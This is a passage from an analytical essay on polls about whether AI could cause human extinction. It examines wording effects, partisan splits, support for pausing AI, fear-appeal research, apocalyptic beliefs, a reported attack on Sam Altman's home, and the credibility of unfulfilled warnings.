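| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 2026 | Adults in nine countries | Which three causes of human extinction are likeliest? | 9–16% included AI or robots |

The questions in the table are condensed, but they keep the differences that matter.

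### Why the figures differ

Headlines often combine strong and mild answers. Quinnipiac's 73 percent includes both "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned", and Politico's total of about two-thirds includes people who saw only a moderate risk. Counting only the stronger answers gives 38 percent for Quinnipiac and 37 percent for Politico, close to the 33 percent who told ABC's pollsters that the risk was high. The close match may be partly luck, because the three answers don't mean quite the same thing. Still, the polls suggest that roughly a third of American adults take the danger very seriously and that another quarter to a third are uneasy about it.

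People can also be very concerned about something they don't expect to happen. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, because so much is at stake, and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely.

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how concerned they were about different ways the human race might end, and how likely they thought each was. For AI, 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned and 44 percent thought it at least somewhat likely. But for an act of God, 42 percent were concerned and 62 percent thought it likely. Some believers may expect the world to end that way without dreading it.

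The time frame affects people's answers too. In the same survey, 18 percent thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end from any cause within ten years, and 51 percent thought it was at least somewhat likely within a thousand years. Public First asked about AI eventually destroying humanity, so its respondents could have had either period in mind.

Words such as "moderate" and "significant" are just as open to interpretation. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15 percent, like the median respondent in Rethink Priorities' survey, might call the risk moderate, significant or high, depending on which words the pollster offered.

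YouGov's nine-country figures are low mainly because people had to choose between threats. Someone might give nuclear war a 30 percent chance of causing extinction, climate change 25 percent, a pandemic 20 percent and AI 15 percent. They would leave AI out of their top three, even though they think it has about a one in seven chance of killing everyone. When YouGov asked Americans a question of this kind in August 2025, 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

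The 2023 poll let people express concern about as many threats as they liked. Nearly half were concerned about AI, but it ranked fifth out of nine, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), a pandemic (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent).

Extinction also ranks low among the dangers people see in AI itself. In the ABC survey, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent of it eliminating many jobs and 54 percent of it increasing economic inequality, compared with 33 percent for extinction. However, someone who expects AI to take millions of jobs may well think it could cause greater harm too.

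### What people say without a prompt

Naming a danger makes people more likely to express concern about it. Early in the 2023 survey, before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66 percent said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it, although anyone who fears that must also fear the end of the human race.

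Naming the threat more vaguely may have a similar effect. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that in early 2026, 41 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI. Yet it is lower than the 46 percent who were concerned about AI three years earlier, when chatbots were much weaker.

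Rethink Priorities asked people in Britain to name possible causes of human extinction, without suggesting any. Far fewer people named AI than say they are concerned about it when a pollster mentions it first.

An unprompted question measures what comes to mind, so it is a good guide to what people think about from day to day, but it can miss a fear they would sincerely express if asked about it. A prompted question can overstate everyday fear, since someone can tick "somewhat concerned" about AI ending humanity and never think about it again. The 73 percent is therefore better read as the share of people who find the danger believable enough to worry about when asked than as the share who are afraid in daily life.

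### Conditions, order and samples

Some survey questions include a condition that headlines can easily leave out. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects proper safeguards could agree and still be quite relaxed about the future. "Significant harm" could also mean something much milder than extinction.

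Other pollsters have asked whether the danger is plausible at all. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), a British survey, asked whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". It was conducted the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation thread had passed 100 million views. Two people who both put the chance at one in a hundred might disagree about whether that is realistic.

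Even the share of people who say they are concerned about AI varies with the answers a survey offers. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 Americans in the spring of 2026, respondents could tick as many feelings about advances in AI as they liked. Of these respondents, 54 percent ticked "cautious" and 47 percent ticked "concerned". Some who ticked only "cautious" would probably have chosen "somewhat concerned" if that had been the nearest option.

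Changing the questionnaire doesn't always change the result. In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, right after questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought the earlier questions might have frightened people into saying they were concerned. For the second poll, YouGov moved or removed those questions, added eight other threats and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. In both polls, 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned.

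Chance explains little of the range in the table. For a well-drawn sample of *n* people, the margin of error on a percentage is at most about

1 / √*n*

which is 2.2 percentage points for Public First's 2,064 respondents and 2 points for ABC's 2,545. The gap between 73 and 33 percent is far larger. But the margin covers only the luck of who happens to be in the sample. It does not allow for a leading question, or for the possibility that people who volunteer for online surveys differ from everyone else. ABC used a panel that Ipsos recruits by random selection, whereas YouGov chooses respondents from volunteers and weights their answers to match the population.

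### What has changed since 2023

YouGov's 46 percent from 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73 percent from 2026 are not reliable evidence that fear has risen sharply. Quinnipiac's "could threaten human survival" is a lower bar than YouGov's "will cause the end of the human race", and the two pollsters find their respondents in different ways. Measuring a change reliably requires asking the same question repeatedly. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable opinion data on AI over many years is rare.

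Liberals, but not conservatives, have become much more worried about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A similar split appears in Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), which tracks whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

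| Question | Group | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| | Conservatives | 45% | 44% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | Liberal Democrats | 45% | 63% |
| | All Democrats | 46% | 56% |
| | All Republicans | 59% | 49% |
| | All adults | 52% | 52% |

Pew's national figure stayed the same because concern rose by ten points among Democrats and fell by ten points among Republicans. The shift was largest at the ends of the political spectrum, and concern among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties barely changed.

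The rise among liberals in YouGov's results is large, but liberals are a minority. If they make up a quarter of adults, a 19-point rise among them adds only about five points to the national figure.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans many of the same questions about AI twice in one year. It surveyed 1,330 people in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. With samples of that size, a difference of about four percentage points or more between the two surveys is probably not due to chance, though the difference must be larger within a single party. Both surveys ended before the September warnings, so they can show whether opinion was already changing but not how people reacted to the warnings.

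### Did alarming news cause the rise?

Pew surveyed people in June, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their summer security incidents and before Coxon resigned. Liberal Democrats' concern had already risen 18 points since 2023. Pew did not ask about extinction, but this rise is so close to the 19-point rise on YouGov's extinction question that the two probably share some causes. If so, much of the change among liberals came before the news that supposedly caused it.

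The national figure in Pew's surveys had jumped once before, from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. Between those surveys, ChatGPT became widely known and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The figure then stayed between 50 and 52 percent for three years while videos and essays about AI catastrophe drew huge audiences. General concern about AI therefore hasn't closely tracked the spread of frightening stories.

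Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm, about the same as in March despite the events of the summer and September. People could still have become more afraid for humanity, but Quinnipiac's September report gives no earlier figure for concern about human survival.

Public First surveyed people five days after Coxon's thread, so its results may include some temporary alarm. We can't tell how much without an earlier poll that used the same question. The figure was 27 percent in The Argument's poll, from before the summer, and 33 percent in ABC's, from a month after the thread. Fear may have risen, but the gap could equally reflect the difference between "likely" and "high risk", or between registered voters and all adults.

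Demand for regulation shows no obvious jump either. Around the start of the year, 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. In ABC's October survey, two-thirds thought the government was not doing enough, including 80 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. The questions differed slightly, so a small change is possible, but a large shift in opinion in September would probably have left the numbers further apart.

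Even a clear rise would not show that stories about AI catastrophe had caused it. Over the same months, people were also reading about data centres, electricity prices and lost jobs, and many started using AI themselves. AI had also become an issue in the midterm elections, and President Trump had called warnings about it a "hoax", which may have made some liberals more worried and some conservatives less so.

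The split between liberals and conservatives is evidence against the idea that the stories frightened everybody who came across them. But it doesn't show that the stories had no effect on conservatives. Conservatives might have become less worried if they had heard no warnings, in which case the stories kept their concern at 44 percent. A poll can't rule this out because it doesn't measure how worried people would have been without the stories.

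Researchers could do better with a survey that was already under way when the news broke. They could compare people who answered on the morning of 8 September with similar people who answered on the 10th. This would give a reasonable estimate of the combined short-term effect of Coxon's thread and everything else in the news on those days. To isolate the effect of a story, they would need to choose at random who saw it, as in the experiments on AI headlines.

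### Who is more afraid

In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. Much of this gap has little to do with AI, since young people were also about twice as likely to be concerned about human extinction in general. The gap was about as large for asteroids and alien invasions, but the age groups were equally concerned about nuclear weapons and world war.

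*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that young Americans' general concern about AI has continued to rise, with jobs a prominent worry. In ABC's survey, 65 percent of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 or over.

The difference between the parties varies a lot from poll to poll. In Politico's, 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. *Poll* (2026), from the conservative site The Blaze, gives a more detailed breakdown, with 17 percent of each group calling destruction almost certain, and 26 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters choosing "significant" risk. ABC found a wider gap, with 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction.

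Surveys that ask broader questions about AI give mixed results on whether views differ by party. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that views of AI did not closely follow age or party. A few days later, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll for *The Economist*, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov carried out both surveys, so the choice of pollster cannot explain the difference.

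Women were more negative about AI than men in every country in a survey of nearly 14,000 people by the pollster Mandate, discussed in Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*. But the survey covered general attitudes, and women's greater dislike of AI doesn't necessarily mean that more of them expect extinction. Politico found concern about the destruction of humanity among both sexes.

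Religious belief could increase or reduce fear of AI. A person who believes that God will decide how the world ends might dismiss the idea that AI could end it, or might see AI as a sign that the end is near. YouGov's result for an act of God shows that many Americans find a religious ending plausible, but it doesn't show whether those people fear AI more or less than others do.

Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether people who use AI worry about it more. In 2023, 63 percent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. But in a Chapman University survey in the spring of 2026, people who used AI a lot worried about it less, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

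These findings may both be right. Chapman asked about harms such as AI damaging politics, the economy or personal relationships, and someone can be relaxed about those and still worry about extinction. The population of AI users has also changed. In early 2023, frequent users were a small group, probably younger than average and more interested in the subject. In the first wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, in February and March 2026, only 16 percent of Americans had not used AI in the past month, so "users" now includes most Americans.

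Knowing more about AI doesn't reliably reassure people either. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, concludes that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic but can also be more concerned. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, those who scored highest on a test of AI knowledge were especially likely to see the risks as good reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43 percent were worried about a technology ending the human race, about the same share as among everyone else.

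### Other countries

Politico's poll also surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Between 55 and 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results. On average, 12 percent thought destruction almost certain, compared with 17 percent in the United States. Between 22 and 33 percent saw very little or no risk.

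Attitudes to AI in general vary more between countries. In YouGov's nine-country survey, people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States tended to be more negative than those in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Mandate found a similar pattern. Half of Americans and 46 percent of Britons thought AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35 percent of people in continental Europe. According to GovAI's review, people in China and India are often more optimistic than those in Western countries.

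In early November 2026, researchers asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) puts the share who thought them justified at more than 60 percent, but its own figures, 18 percent "definitely" and 41 percent "rather", add up to 59. The fears were most common among older people. Of those over 60, 68 percent called them justified, compared with 49 percent of those under 30. YouGov's American poll found the opposite age pattern. The Russian question was about loss of control, so respondents could have been thinking of something far short of extinction.

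### Support for a pause

Most people in these polls want AI companies to slow down, but the share who want them to stop depends on which other answers the poll offers.

In its second poll of 2023, YouGov randomly divided respondents into three groups and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57 percent in the group given no arguments and 61 percent in the group told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks". In the third group, which was also told that critics thought the risks were exaggerated and feared losing large benefits, support was 60 percent. With about 330 people in each group, the margin of error was over five points, so the arguments might have had a small effect that YouGov couldn't detect.

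Timing may have mattered more. Shortly after the technology leaders published their letter, YouGov used the version with only their warning in its larger poll, and 69 percent supported a pause. Days later, with the same wording, support was 61 percent. The surrounding questions had also changed, so the news fading is only one possible reason for the drop.

In a September 2026 Politico poll, 48 percent of Americans chose the view that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue for the sake of significant benefits. The rest didn't know. This doesn't mean that support had fallen since 2023, because a six-month pause on some kinds of AI is a much smaller request than a pause with no stated end. Across the six countries polled, support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain,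 according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

When surveys offer slowing down as an option, many people prefer it to stopping. Quinnipiac gave Americans four options, and 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, while 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. In a CBS survey, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, most thought the United States needed to develop it faster than China, and many expected it to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs.

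When the pollster Opinium offered people in Britain both a pause and a permanent stop, 37 percent wanted to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and another 18 percent wanted development to stop altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Together they make up 55 percent, slightly more than Politico's British figure for a pause.

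People still wanted caution in October. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which eight in ten people wanted AI kept under human control. Someone can want that without believing AI will cause extinction. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, while 38 percent were very concerned about human survival.

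Distrust of the companies probably adds to that support. Only 24 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26 percent thought such warnings were marketing. Many people seem to think these leaders are sincere about the danger but can't be trusted to manage it.

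### Nobody has asked about a restart

No published poll appears to have asked whether people expect AI to destroy civilisation and leave a few survivors to start again.

Existing polls can't be used to measure how many people fear a collapse that leaves survivors. "Human extinction" rules out survivors, but "destroy humanity" and "threaten human survival" are vaguer. A respondent who imagined ruined cities and a few million people living off the land could have agreed with either of the vaguer phrases. Some of Quinnipiac's 73 percent may have been thinking of a collapse like this, but we can't tell how many.

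Pollsters have asked about parts of the restart story. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59 percent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", which resembles the overreach that begins many restart stories. But 66 percent also agreed that it would let humanity "push beyond its current limits", which could be either a hope or a fear.

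In ABC's survey, 62 percent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. This fear resembles the one behind Forster's *The Machine Stops*, but ABC did not ask what would happen if the AI then broke down.

A better survey would ask about each ending separately. It could ask people to estimate the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a collapse from which civilisation recovers, a permanent collapse, human extinction, or none of these, with the four percentages adding up to 100. A person who expected a restart would then give a high number to the first outcome and a low one to extinction. The researchers would need another question about whether an earlier civilisation had already destroyed itself with AI, because someone could believe that without expecting it to happen again.

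## What the fear leads people to do

Most American voters who think AI is likely to wipe out humanity don't treat it as a top political issue. In The Argument's poll of early summer 2026, 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. According to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a quarter of all voters held that view and left AI out of their top two.

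About 2 percent of voters, then, both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. That is roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in 18 of other voters. Both fractions are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to *priority*, meaning how high a person ranks an issue among those that should get attention or decide a vote.

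The "don't care" in the title is too strong, because someone who could pick only two issues might have chosen the cost of living and health care but put AI third.

### Why so few make it a priority

There are at least four plausible explanations for the gap, and a pollster could test each of them.

| Explanation | What a voter might think | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow answers | "Likely, I suppose" | The same people answer differently a few weeks later |
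| Distance in time | "Not for ages" | People who expect extinction soon rank AI higher |
| Helplessness | "Nothing I do will matter" | People rank AI higher after hearing about a workable remedy |
| Trust | "Somebody will deal with it" | People who trust companies and the government rank AI lower |

Trust looks like the weakest of the four. Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, and about two-thirds think the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI. Distance in time may matter more, but in Menon and Zhang's experiment on AI and jobs, earlier dates did not make people significantly more alarmed.

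Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares the issue to abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI a priority. The Argument's poll came before the summer's security incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so asking the same two questions again would be a fair test of whether alarming news is enough to make AI a priority.

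Helplessness is harder to dismiss because people who feel it are nearly right, if they consider only their own interests. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* quotes a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny, who called extinction risks "market failures" because nobody gets a perceptible benefit from their own investment in reducing them.

Suppose a million people campaign for safer AI and together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. If they contribute equally, each lowers it by one in 100 million. That is too small for anyone to notice in their own life, but across eight billion people it is equivalent to saving 80 lives. Someone with almost no reason to join for their own safety can therefore have a very good reason to join for everyone's. That reason would be stronger still if the calculation included future generations.

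If people have barely thought about extinction, campaigners might persuade them to give it higher priority by explaining the danger. But if people have thought about it and feel powerless, another frightening video could make matters worse.

### When fear leads to action

Psychologists have studied this problem mainly in health campaigns. A *fear appeal* is a message that warns people about a danger so that they will act on it, such as a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. One of the best-known accounts of how such messages work is the *extended parallel process model*, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992.

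In Witte's model, a person first judges how bad a threat would be (*severity*) and whether it could happen to them (*susceptibility*). If the threat seems minor or remote, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the remedy would work (*response efficacy*) and whether they could carry it out (*self-efficacy*). If they think both are true, they try to deal with the danger. If not, they try to deal with the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the messenger is exaggerating.

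A smoker who hears about lung cancer can stop smoking, which is hard but works. Someone who hears that superintelligence will kill everyone can write to a politician, but may doubt that it will help. An international treaty might work, but only governments can sign one. Coxon's thread likewise describes a severe threat and, as Forlini complained, does not say what people should do about it.

The model shouldn't be used to diagnose everyone who dismisses the danger. Some people may be managing their fear, but others have looked at the argument and found it weak, and both groups can give the same answer in a survey.

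Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 samples and about 27,000 people. In each experiment, one group received a frightening message and a comparison group received a milder one or none. They measured the difference in people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour as

*d* = (average with the frightening message − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

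The average *d* was 0.29. If the scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 58 percent chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would be more in line with its advice than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group. The chance would be 50 percent if the message had no effect.

| Type of message | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Tells people the remedy works or that they can carry it out | 0.43 |
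| Doesn't tell them either | 0.21 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 |

Frightening messages worked about twice as well when they also reassured people about the remedy. Those without reassurance still had a small effect, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired. However, most experimenters did not vary the reassurance themselves, so messages with and without it may also have differed in other ways.

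In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (*d* = −0.05). The range of uncertainty was wide (−0.34 to 0.24), so a modest benefit or harm is possible. A campaigner therefore can't assume that "everyone will die" will move people more than a milder warning.

*Threatening communication* reaches a less favourable conclusion from much less evidence. It includes only the six experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and then measured what people did. In those, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people had an effective remedy they felt able to use (*d* = 0.31). When people had no such remedy, *Threatening communication* found no effect, whereas Tannenbaum and colleagues found a small benefit. Six experiments can't settle that disagreement, but the smaller analysis has the advantage of measuring only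 behaviour, while the larger one also includes what people thought or said they would do.

Neither result transfers easily to AI. Over 80 percent of the samples in the larger analysis were about health, where people can usually protect themselves. Only 13 samples were about the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24, with an uncertainty range from almost zero (0.02) to 0.45. In roughly four in five of the samples, researchers measured the effect within a day, while a campaign for a treaty would have to keep people interested for years.

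A warning about AI would therefore probably work better if it included a small, specific request, such as contacting a named politician about a bill before a vote. But the requested action would have to address the danger. In its headline on the Opinium poll, LBC said nearly a quarter of Britons had reduced their use of AI after the "doomsday" warnings. Using a chatbot less is easy and may feel like doing something, but it will hardly affect whether a company builds superintelligence unless a great many people do it.

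### People who expect the world to end

In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, Matthew Billet and three other psychologists tested whether people who believe the world is about to end give up on the future. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people.

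The questionnaire measures five beliefs about the end of the world: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence a person has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. Nearly one in three participants thought it would come in their lifetime, according to Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026).

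Each participant then read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological risks included unregulated AI. Participants rated how serious the risk was and how much harm from it they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as imposing martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget.

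| Belief about the end of the world | How people with this belief responded to the risks |
|---|---|
| It is close | Saw them as more severe and supported extreme action more |
| Humans will cause it | Saw them as more severe |
| A divine force will cause it | Supported extreme action less |
| It will be a good thing | Tolerated more risk but also supported extreme action more |

People who thought the end was near tended to want more action. Billet told DW that these people fear dangers such as climate change, pandemics and AI more than other people do and want "costly action to stop them".

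This seems to conflict with The Argument's poll, where people who expected extinction rarely made AI a priority. The different questions may explain this, since Billet's participants considered one danger they had just read about and did not have to choose between it and the cost of living. A person can support drastic action against AI when asked about it and still vote based on other issues.

Belief in a divine cause fits the fear-appeal model quite well, because if God has decided how the world will end, no human remedy would work. Billet says in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* that someone who thinks humans will cause an apocalypse through climate change will respond to environmental policy very differently from someone who believes in "divine prophecy".

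The result for people who look forward to the end of the world is stranger, because they have little obvious reason to want martial law to prevent it. The researchers called it puzzling. Some of these people may imagine the extreme action as part of the upheaval that leads to a better world, but the survey didn't ask about that.

All these results are correlations. The researchers controlled for conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe in conspiracies, but another factor could still explain both the beliefs and the responses. Only about a fifth of the participants, or roughly 280 people, read about technological risks, so the study is better evidence about global dangers in general than about AI.

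### What a restart might change

A restart story is more consoling than an extinction story because some people survive. It is unclear whether this makes people less willing to act. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016) describes studies in which the consolation was a belief in literal immortality. Other people hope to live on only symbolically, through their children, their work or their culture, and extinction would end that. A restart would preserve some of it, though less than it might seem if the survivors forget everyone who came before them.

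On this reasoning, people who like restart stories might find the end of civilisation easier to accept. But Billet's puzzling result is a reason not to assume that people who accept it won't act. His questionnaire also asked about the end of the world rather than a collapse with survivors. A story about a solar flare and pyramids may not change anyone's beliefs about either.

The idea of an endless cycle may matter more than the survivors, because a listener who thinks people will always rebuild the machine has no remedy to consider. A storyteller could avoid this problem by letting the survivors remember what went wrong and choose differently. Petrova suggests that future research cover cultures that see time as cyclical, which might show whether belief in recurring catastrophes discourages people from trying to prevent the next one.

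### Campaigning and violence

Most people who act on a fear of AI do so peacefully, by signing open letters, contacting politicians, joining protests or changing jobs. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more advanced AI, uses petitions and public education. The sacrifice involved varies widely, from the seconds it takes to sign a letter to the job and unvested shares that Coxon gave up.

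At least one person is accused of turning to violence. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors allege that he carried out both attacks and had travelled to the city to kill Altman, according to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He faces state charges, including the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and federal charges over the firebomb.

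The main evidence about motive is a document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama. Its first part called for killing AI executives and investors, its second was about "our impending extinction", and its third was a letter to Altman, according to Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity*. Earlier in the year, Moreno-Gama had published an essay, "A Eulogy for Man", that blamed the danger on "a few insecure men at the top", according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026).

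Both texts support the view that he feared extinction, and the essay shows why it matters where readers place the blame. The remedy for a race between companies and countries is a law or a treaty, but a reader who blames a few named men could conclude that the remedy is to get rid of them. Besides being wrong, that would not reduce the risk, because the other executives, their companies and their rivals abroad would carry on.

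Other claims about him are less certain. He had used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on the chat service Discord, according to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher whose work David Sacks cited against the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The name refers to the war against thinking machines in *Dune*. If he did use it, he may have seen himself as a character in a story about catastrophe, but a username is weak evidence of what made someone violent.

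The Decoder first described him as an apparent follower of PauseAI, then added the group's reply. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he was not one of its activists. It said he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, and that the moderators had warned him about one of them. PauseAI has an obvious interest in playing down the connection, and its opponents have an interest in emphasising it.

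Fear of extinction may also not be the whole explanation. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that new details about Moreno-Gama's mental health emerged at a hearing on 8 July. The judge set a date for a preliminary hearing to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial, so the case against him was still unproven. In June, police were also trying to identify a suspected co-conspirator, a woman who had called his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

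Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car appeared to shoot at Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. Thubron mentions no motive, so it would be wrong to count this as a second attack inspired by fear of AI.

If 27 percent of registered voters think extinction is likely, that is tens of millions of Americans, and almost none of them have attacked anyone, so the belief alone is a very poor predictor of violence. But among that many people, even a very rare reaction can lead to an attack. PauseAI argues that people with serious concerns need peaceful ways to act on them, or some may act alone. This argument fits the fear-appeal model, though nobody has shown that joining a campaign makes a frightened person less likely to become violent. Altman himself wrote in a post after the attack that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

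### Warnings that do not come true

Some people worry that if the catastrophe predicted in warnings about AI doesn't arrive, the public will ignore later warnings about real dangers, as the villagers do in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf.

Research on weather warnings gives this worry some support. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) estimated that American tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. But after two hurricanes in 1996, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that an earlier unnecessary evacuation had little effect on whether people in the Carolinas left their homes the next time.

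Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) tested the effect in an experiment where participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare, and a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more, because they could then see that a warning might be reasonable even if the roads stayed clear.

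A warning of extinction differs from a tornado warning in that people can't learn from a long series of hits and misses. They can still ask how much a forecaster deserves to lose credit when the date passes. Suppose someone starts out undecided between two views: that the forecaster is right to put the chance of extinction this decade at *r*, and that there is no risk at all. If humanity survives the decade, the chance that the forecaster was right becomes

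(1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*)

If a reader thinks a forecast of catastrophe is as likely to be right as the view that there is no risk, and no catastrophe happens, the reader's confidence in the forecast should fall from 50 to 47 percent if it gave a 10 percent chance, and to 9 percent if it gave a 90 percent chance. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within the next decade would therefore lose little credibility if everyone were still alive in 2036, while a confident prophecy would lose most of it.

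The public may not make this distinction, because people who repeat a warning can easily leave out its probability. For example, many people who know only the title of *AI 2027* may call it a failed prophecy on 1 January 2028, even though its extinction ending takes place around 2030.

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Before the year 2000, programmers warned that many computers would misread the new date, and companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Some of the spending was probably unnecessary, but nobody can test what would have happened without the repairs. If safety work prevented an AI catastrophe, those who had paid for it would have the same difficulty showing that it had been needed.

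### What believers do when the date passes

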